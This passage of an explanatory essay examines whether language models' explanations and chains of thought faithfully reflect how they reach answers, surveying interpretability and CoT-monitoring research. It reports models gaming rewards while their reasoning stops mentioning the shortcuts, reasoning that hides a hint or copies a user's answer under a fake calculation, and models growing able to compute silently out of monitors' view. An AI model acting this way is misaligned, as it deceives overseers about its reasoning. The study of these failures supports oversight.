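GPT-4 was able to use good explanations. When Mills and colleagues built an artificial model with a simple known rule and described the rule vaguely, the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Explanations also gave no clear overall benefit to ten people who made similar predictions about one of the real models, although the model's own explanations helped them with hiring decisions.

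Several differences could account for the contrast with Mayne and colleagues. The models dated from 2023, and training has improved a great deal since then. They had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, but size alone can't be the reason, since Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain of all. GPT-4 also saw ten of the model's answers before each prediction, while Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw one. Ten answers already reveal much of a model's tendencies, so an explanation has less to add.

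*Would this change your answer?* reports newer and more mixed results. The researchers searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and changed the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a user's program contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models on explanations of such cases. The trained models' own explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

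Mayne and colleagues' records list a few features, nearly all of which a person would expect to matter. Picking the right cause from such a list is probably easier than identifying a quirk nobody would think of, such as the effect of a parameter's name.

### Whether this is only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that nearly every test described so far measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because it compares one output with another without examining how the model produced either. A model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and still produce outputs that agree. They think consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. When they ran several existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing.

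Parcalabescu and Frank's method, CC-SHAP, hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. This gets a little closer to how the model handles the input. But the answer and the explanation could both depend on the patient's age in different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank call their method a measure of consistency too.

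Mayne and colleagues' test also examines outputs, so it can't resolve the objection if faithfulness requires a correct account of the mechanism. But the heart patient asked whether a younger man would have got a different answer, which is also a question about outputs. If explanations reliably let observers predict the model's answers for patients of different ages, they give him the information he asked for, even if nobody knows which parameters were involved.

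An explanation can still help with prediction without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed what the program had relied on. Similarly, a predictor might expect no change after reading that a diagnosis is clear-cut, whatever reasons the explanation gives. The predictors expected too many changes to begin with, so part of the gain may have come from this.

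Consistency on ordinary cases is also weak evidence about a model that has a motive to conceal something. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that good average results may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### Randomness, wording and unnatural inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail for language models, and that tests which alter the input are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations. They give a reason for each assumption:

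- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference between two outputs need not reflect a difference in reasoning.
- Two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. Removing a comma can change the answer.
- A model may ignore the part of the input a researcher has removed and answer from what it learned in training. Removing words can also make the text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

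Mayne and colleagues have a good reply to the objection about randomness. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the highest gain possible for a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. It was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so most of the shortfall had some other cause. Randomness still helped determine each particular answer, and a fully faithful explanation would say when the answer could easily have gone the other way. Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that mentioned this.

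Their reply about wording is weaker. They described the model's role in three ways (for example, as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist) and got gains of 27.4, 29.9 and 26.3 per cent. They tried this with one model on three datasets, and didn't test stray commas. The design of the test gives better protection. The predictor faces the same erratic answers with and without the explanation, so those answers lower its accuracy in both conditions but can't easily make useless explanations look useful.

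The complaint about unnatural inputs applies much more to Matton and colleagues' edited questions than to real patients' records. Comparing real records also doesn't require each feature to contribute independently, since two features can change at once. But the test is narrow, because all seven datasets called for a choice between two answers, and most of what people ask language models to explain isn't such a choice.

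### Why these explanations help when general self-reports don't

Explanations help predict a model's answers even though, as Blandfort and Pawar found, models can barely forecast their own behaviour. This is partly because explaining is the easier task. A forecast covers many situations, but to explain one diagnosis, a model only has to pick out the two or three most important features from a short list. The predictor then works out what those features imply for a nearly identical patient.

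Models do much worse when they have to specify what would change their answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven models to revise an input so that their own answer would change to a given target. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B correctly worked out that a parcel weighed 16 pounds and then had to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given that problem. On school maths problems, most models succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. They did better on other tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

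The order of the answer and the explanation may also matter. Mayne and colleagues randomized which came first. When the explanation did, it was part of the model's input for the answer, so it could have helped determine that answer. General self-reports don't have this connection to the behaviour they describe.

But the two findings may be compatible. Blandfort and Pawar's models seemed to predict themselves from a general theory of how AI systems behave, and Mayne and colleagues' predictors got most of their benefit from explanations by other models. Neither finding shows much sign of knowledge that only the model itself has. The results may differ because a general theory works well for medical records, since different models have learned much the same things about age and heart disease.

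Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Seeing a model's chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. But Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and still added 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers, so most of its value was information about the passage rather than about Llama. In one example, the chain of thought even discussed the second question, so GPT-5-mini could almost read the answer from it.

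Explanations that the models gave after answering added only 3 to 4 points. (Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 family, whose explanations were more useful than their much longer reasoning texts, so the best kind of explanation probably depends on the task.)

None of these tests measures whether the model intends or understands anything. The predictor needs an explanation that contains a definite claim, such as that age made a difference, but it doesn't matter whether anyone is asserting it. Hong and Roth also tried explanations that no model had composed. Software removed parts of the passage to find the sentence that most affected the answer, then inserted that sentence into a fixed template saying the model had mainly relied on it. These explanations added 10 to 17 points, far more than the ones the models wrote after answering. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same kind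 of evidence as one fluent sentence, the improvement shrank to about 2 points.

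## Whether reasoning written before the answer explains it

Hong and Roth found that the text a model generated before answering was a far better guide to its next answer than an explanation it gave afterwards. Only the earlier text could have affected the answer, though the two can read alike.

Suppose the model in the heart case first writes, in a few sentences, that the patient is over 40, that his flat ST segment is a warning sign and that his blood pressure is reassuring, and then answers "yes". If it would have answered "no" without the sentence about the ST segment, that sentence is one of the actual causes of the diagnosis, and the patient can read it.

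It is also possible that the model would have output "yes" without any of those sentences, or that something they don't mention led to both the sentences and the answer.

### What the text is for

In a standard language model, information moves forward through the text only as it moves up through the layers. An activation at layer 10 can affect layer 11 at later positions, but never layer 9. A model with 64 layers can therefore carry out only about 64 layers' worth of sequential steps. To go further, it has to output a token, which becomes input to the bottom layer on the next run.

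In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist calls the chain of thought (CoT) a bottleneck. A calculation too long for one pass through the model's layers has to leave something in the text, where people can read it, but a shorter one may leave nothing.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to solve certain problems with the help of a row of meaningless dots, which gave the models more positions to compute at but no words to reason with. Critics of chains of thought cite this experiment as a reason to doubt that the visible steps produce the answer. nostalgebraist replies that the models needed special training to use the dots, and that dots can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Both points are fair. The experiment shows that useful computation can happen behind text that doesn't describe it, but dots are a poor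 substitute for reasoning text on problems with many dependent steps.

### Thinking aloud

Psychologists drew a similar distinction between two kinds of report. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended having people think aloud while they solve a problem. Someone multiplying 24 by 36, for example, might say "four 36s are 144." Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what they are attending to at that moment, and that doing so slows them down without changing how they solve the problem.

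Ericsson and Simon trusted two other kinds of report less. People who describe their thinking afterwards have to remember it, and may fill the gaps with guesses. People who have to explain each step as they go look for reasons they would not otherwise have considered, which can change their thinking. Ericsson and Simon also said that many questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson relied on were about information the participants had never attended to, so the participants could only guess. A shopper who never noticed the order of the stockings could not have mentioned it even while choosing.

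Thinking aloud is incomplete too. A practised doctor may recognise a condition at a glance and have no intermediate steps to report.

A chain of thought, like thinking aloud, comes before the answer, but there is more reason to think it helps cause the answer. A person who mutters while multiplying would probably get the same result in silence, because the muttering is mostly a by-product. A model will often fail at a hard problem without its reasoning text, so the text is more like the working someone does on paper.

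A model's written reasoning has a weaker claim to be an accurate report than a person's thinking aloud. Ericsson and Simon had a theory of why what people say while thinking aloud should match what they are attending to. Nobody has an equally good theory of why a sentence in a model's reasoning, such as "his ST segment is a warning sign", should match the model's activations. Developers mostly reward reasoning text for leading to right answers, and text can do that without describing the computation behind it.

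### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning by changing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic published the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one, they cut a chain of thought off partway and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they put a mistake into the chain and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the written reasoning.

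In the heart case, a researcher might delete everything in the reasoning after "the patient is over 40", or replace "flat ST segment" with "normal ST segment" there, while leaving the patient's record unchanged. If the model still outputs "yes", the sentence about the ST segment made no difference to the answer on that occasion.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning. They suggested that a larger model can often answer without it, so the finding need not mean that models become less honest as they grow. In support, they measured how often the answer changed when they removed the reasoning entirely, and this strongly predicted the results of the other tests.

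nostalgebraist objects to the tests with a story about a psychology experiment. An experimenter asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to supply the last word. If you say "French", you have contradicted the reasoning that came out of your mouth, and by the logic of the test you are unfaithful. But you have also given the right answer, and you would never have produced that reasoning yourself.

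The story is a valid objection to the test with inserted mistakes. It is a weaker objection to cutting the text short, which adds no false words to the reasoning, although a model in normal use rarely has to answer partway through its reasoning. Both tests measure whether the model needed its reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. A model might settle on "yes" because of the patient's age, generate a sentence that says so, and then answer from the same internal state without using the sentence. The sentence would be true even though deleting it would not change the answer.

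### When the answer does depend on the text

A model's answer could depend on its written reasoning, and so pass the test, but not in the way a human reader would think. In nostalgebraist's example, the text appears to argue for an answer on one ground, but its wording is a hidden code for a different argument that only the model uses.

An ordinary remark from the user can have a similar effect. Suppose the user asks whether a patient has heart disease and mentions that a famous cardiologist suspects it. The model then generates three sentences about the warning signs in the record and none about the reassuring ones, and answers "yes" because of those sentences. Removing them would change the answer, so the reasoning passes a test of whether the answer depends on it. But the cardiologist's opinion determined which sentences the model generated, and none of them mentions it.

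Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found evidence that a hint can shape a model's written steps without appearing in them, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test because they didn't name the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. Both results can hold because the steps led to the answer but left out the hint that had shaped them. A patient who only wants to check the medical argument for a diagnosis may be satisfied with such an explanation, but it misleads a patient who asks whether anything besides his test results affected the diagnosis.

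### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), make the fullest case that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer. They wanted to correct a common habit. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and about a quarter presented the technique as a way of making a model interpretable. Among the 42 medical papers the share was 38 per cent. (When the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83.)

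For a chain of reasoning to be faithful, they require that it be sound, that the answer depend on it, and that it disclose all the relevant causes. In one kind of failure they collect, a model gets an intermediate step wrong but continues as if it had got it right. For example, when finding the perimeter of a triangle, it calculates the long side as 16 but then adds the correct length, 13, to the other sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have obtained the 13 in some way that the text doesn't record.

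They also argue that the problem is more basic than individual mistakes, because a model works on many things in parallel while a text presents one step after another. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 times 12 is 144, run through a method for finding roots, and match the question to similar ones in its training. A chain of thought will usually describe only one of these routes. If a researcher blocks that route, another may still produce the same answer.

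This evidence shows that nobody should take a chain of thought as a complete record, but some of it is less relevant than it looks. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with remembered sums, but it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers asked for that explanation after the model had answered, so it is evidence about later explanations, not about reasoning written before the answer.

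Barez and colleagues' requirement of soundness is also out of place in a test of faithfulness. Suppose a model misreads a blood pressure, records the misreading in its reasoning and answers accordingly. The reasoning is medically wrong, but it accurately explains what went wrong. Barez and colleagues would have to call it unfaithful, even though an engineer trying to fix the model would find it more useful than a flawless argument that the model hadn't used.

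### What people may leave out

nostalgebraist thinks such findings have encouraged a lazy contempt for reading what models write. People don't list every influence on their decisions either. They may not be aware of all of them, and a complete list would be unreadably long. So why expect more from a model? Researchers who study the inside of models also put up with tools that miss things. They know that one part of a model can compensate when they disable another, and they don't conclude that their tools are worthless.

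This argument is a narrower version of the parity argument, and it is right that human explanations are selective. An engineer explaining why a shuttle exploded can leave out the oxygen, but still has to mention the seals. People can usually omit background conditions and minor influences, but not the one thing that changed the outcome, which is what models have been caught omitting in hint tests. If a doctor made a diagnosis because a colleague told her to, and then cited only the patient's age, the fact that all explanations are incomplete would not excuse her.

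nostalgebraist later added a note conceding that the post had misdescribed the best-known hint experiment, while maintaining that the main conclusion survived. It does survive in a modest form. The experiments show that chains of thought sometimes leave out decisive causes, and that is compatible with their containing a lot of true information.

There is direct evidence that reasoning written before an answer explains it. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. In that reasoning, the other model often spelled out a plan to get around the task, which would be unlikely if the reasoning were unrelated to what the model did.

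But more text doesn't always help. Exame also reports a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't give the number of records or explain the difference, so this single comparison is weak evidence. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable, much as one-sided explanations made wrong answers convincing to Palod and colleagues' participants.

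The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues say they don't demand a one-to-one match with the model's computations, and they allow that on hard problems the chain of thought may be part of the computation. For his part, nostalgebraist says nobody should trust the text blindly. They differ mostly in their starting point. His advice to read the text in good faith is sensible for someone looking for misbehaviour, because a single frank sentence can reveal it. Barez and colleagues' caution is the better guide for the heart patient, who needs to know that the text leaves out nothing decisive and can't learn that by reading it.

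### Training the reasoning to look right

nostalgebraist expected chains of thought to become unfaithful if training pushed models away from revealing their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers evidence of this from a training run in which the grading could see the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work.

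Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures.

| Over the course of the training run | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about such shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61 per cent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26 per cent |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

The model seems to have taken more shortcuts and mentioned them less, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. If the signs in the solutions are a fair count, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned.

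This was one small run, and it did not produce a released model. But the same thing could happen elsewhere, because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the second is often easier. The same applies to any reward that depends on how the reasoning reads. If raters prefer a calm, balanced discussion of a patient's symptoms, training can produce that tone without changing how the model reaches its diagnosis, which makes the text more convincing but a less accurate record of that process.

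Google's stated policy, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Developers can break such a policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the part of training that assigns rewards. The error had also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it.

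Not every kind of training on reasoning has this effect. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2025), first taught a model to admit when a hint had influenced it, then gave it training that rewarded following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, the model still exploited hints but usually admitted it. Only 6 per cent of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88 per cent for a model without the first stage. The later hints were new to the model, but the result may not extend to ordinary questions, where other training that worked on hints has done little.

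*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a more general method. It rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. Nobody has to judge whether the reasoning looks good. The method made the reasoning more useful to monitors in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, including one trained against a monitor. In principle, a private code could get the same reward as plain English, so the reward doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. The improvement for monitors suggests that it mostly did in these tests.

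### Reasoning that is never written

All of this assumes that a model needs to write its reasoning down, which is becoming less true. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for the UK government's AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Among other things, they measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40.

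OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, traces the trend to the basic training that makes models better at predicting text. The better a model predicts, the more it can work out before it outputs anything. Some design changes add to the effect. One runs the text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets a model take more steps in sequence before it has to output a token, so less of its work has to pass through the text it writes. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design, according to draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can solve a problem silently doesn't necessarily do so when it has room to write.

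The argument for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. A model probably still needs written reasoning for a proof with hundreds of dependent steps. It almost certainly doesn't need it to answer a yes-or-no question from a short list of a patient's age, heart trace and blood tests, since models could do that in a single pass years ago. The model may write several careful paragraphs of reasoning before giving the heart patient his answer, but they may have influenced it no more than an explanation written afterwards.

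## Explanations taken from inside the model

Researchers can explain a model's answers without relying on what it writes about itself. Like a mechanic working out why a car won't start, they find a part that seems responsible, change it and see what happens. This doesn't require the model to mean, intend or know anything. On this proposal, which guides much of the field of mechanistic interpretability, an explanation of a model is a causal account of its computation, tested by intervening in that computation. The researcher, not the model, does the explaining, and the researcher has beliefs and can defend or retract the account.

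### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

Looking at the model's neurons (the small units that do much of its computing) doesn't settle this, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable network to reproduce what the neurons compute, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. This network uses 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. For each prompt, the researchers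 drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the final output. They then removed the weaker connections and grouped similar features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". But the graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the strength of these features in the original model.

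| Change inside the model | Output in place of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, made the model answer with the capital of California. This should not have happened if the "Texas" features had played no part in the answer, so it is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state. The model also had a shortcut, since the graph contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

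People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and these tests fit that kind of question. The "Dallas" features explain why the output was Austin rather than another capital, and the "say a capital" features explain why it was a capital at all.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model added 36 and 59 in one way but described another, the schoolbook method. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

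The researchers also checked the graph for the model's answer in the conversation where it gave its schoolbook account, and again found the rough estimate and the memorised table. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. If so, there was no reason to expect its explanation to match how it adds.

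The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text where a reader would hardly have expected addition. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model was apparently adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

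The same method can show where a chain of thought came from. In one test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, the model had instead divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one.

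The graph could not show why the model used the user's answer at all, because the stand-in copies the model's attention to earlier positions without explaining it. If a cardiologist's opinion had influenced a diagnosis in the same way, a graph might show how the model used the opinion but not why it gave the opinion any weight.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They warn that failing to find a problem in a safety check would be very weak evidence that there is none.

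Some of their tests are also weaker than they look, because the interventions guarantee that certain effects on other features will match the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento, because these could have failed to appear.

Barez and colleagues, in their survey of research on models' internal workings, note recent calls for the field's claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Intervention tests make a claim falsifiable. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended work on attribution graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has published the results.

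### Translating an activation into English

Reading an attribution graph takes a trained person an hour or two, before any follow-up tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method whose results anyone can read. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the code is English text:

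1. The researchers take an activation from the model they want to understand.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go. It generates a few short passages describing it.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those passages and outputs an activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

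Without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. Later they penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of these summaries. This method does not need the known experimental results from which Li and colleagues' models learned to explain their own computations.

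The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. The double bars with the exponent stand for squared distance. A system that always output the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If the average gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor gave 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The systems in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula compares activations, not claims, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the sentences are true.

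The researchers also tested whether the text was connected to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house".

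This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd (one ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat"). Still, it is the same kind of intervention as replacing Texas with California, and it is good evidence that the word "rabbit" in the description referred to something that affected the rhyme.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can be good enough to rebuild an activation without accurately describing what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the first claim. If so, replacing the second with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the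 reconstruction score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him but is wrong about what he did.

In the heart case, a verbalizer might describe an activation as "a man over 40, whose age points to heart disease". "A man over 40" could be enough to identify the activation, so the claim the patient cares about, that his age points to heart disease, would go unchecked. The activation might also carry information about his age that the model never used. Kwon found something similar in models whose activations reflected what a user wanted but whose replies often ignored it.

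Two studies of released systems for small open models support part of the objection. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to test which of two texts fitted an activation better. The verbalizer's own text fitted better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than versions of itself with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered single claims and found that only about 2 per cent of the specific ones detectably affected the reconstruction. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive.

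Both studies tested claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check, but not claims about what an internal state is for. Still, if the reconstruction score can barely detect a false statement about a trademark, there is little reason to trust it to detect a false one about the model's purposes.

### What the developers say in reply

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this. They note that the reconstruction score does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They also found many false claims about the input in the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. They recommend reading its output for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because those are more often true.

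They also found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor may only be doing better when the wording is close to the original text, since true claims about a text tend to be the closest to it.

The developers' better reply is that they don't rely on the score alone. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the verbalizer's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The developers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. In another case, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had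 worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such checks are independent but argue they are missing where people most need them. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. When the developers made test prompts more realistic, signs of this belief tended to become less common in the verbalizer's text. But the same would have happened with a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked. Šekrst and Geld would therefore report what identifies a state separately from claims about what it does, and label those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. This rule is sensible, especially since Anthropic subtitled its announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

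An answer to the heart patient's question is easier to check than a claim about a hidden belief, because someone can change his age and run the model again. It is less clear that a verbalizer would help answer it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small model multiple-choice questions, each with a mark beside one option. The mark was beside the right answer in every question except the last, where it was beside a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they tested whether the verbalizer's text showed that the mark had caused the error.

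Performance on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving. Changes to the method that helped on most other tests made no difference here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, the patient might read an entirely truthful description of an activation and still not know whether a younger man would have got a different answer.

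### Whose concepts they are

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise a different objection, which is that researchers supply the concepts they claim to find. No feature comes with the label "Texas". Someone looks at the texts that activate it, gives it a name and groups it with others. Pafla and colleagues call this ontological scaffolding. The danger is that researchers will impose their own categories on a system, then read them back off it as if they had discovered them. (They also say that the method gives interpretable graphs for about 35 per cent of prompts, where the original paper has about a quarter.)

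The labels are simplifications. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's law and government, which has no obvious bearing on where Dallas is. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the interventions' effects. If the labels "Texas" and "California" did not describe anything in the model, swapping the features should not have changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. The intervention tests the labels as well as the graph, because a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction about the output.

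A label can pass the test without being exactly right. In the Dallas example, "Texas" and "the place whose capital is Austin" predict the same results, and it would take other prompts to tell them apart. The addition example is also evidence against the objection, because researchers who found only what they expected would probably have found the model carrying the one, not making a rough estimate near 92.

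Pafla and colleagues have a stronger argument about what such accounts leave out. Features that nobody can name are hard to include in an explanation, and the stand-in's errors appear in the graph as uninterpreted gaps. An intervention can show that "Texas" mattered, but not that people have a word for every important part of the computation.

### Accounts that don't know who is asking

A tested account of a model's computation can meet Grice's maxim of Quality better than any self-explanation, because there is direct evidence for it, but it does much worse on his other maxims. Lindsey and colleagues found that describing even simple answers faithfully seemed to require an overwhelmingly large causal graph. They call much of this graph "boring". When the model solves an addition problem, for instance, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, or that the output should be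 a number. The model needs these features, much as the Challenger fire needed oxygen, but few people would want them in an explanation.

Verbalizers produce readable text, but far too much of it. Each activation yields up to about 500 tokens, so a 200-token patient record could produce up to about 100,000 tokens from a single layer. Verbalizers also don't answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a system that answers questions may guess what the questioner has in mind. But a patient who wants to know about his age may get several paragraphs about the format of his medical record.

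Shortening the account means choosing which causes to mention, and the graph doesn't determine that choice. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for those biases contributed only weakly, less than ordinary recipe features, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A cook might want to know that the model recommends chocolate in almost any recipe, while someone checking the model for hidden aims would want to know about the biases.

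## Judging explanations by what they let people do

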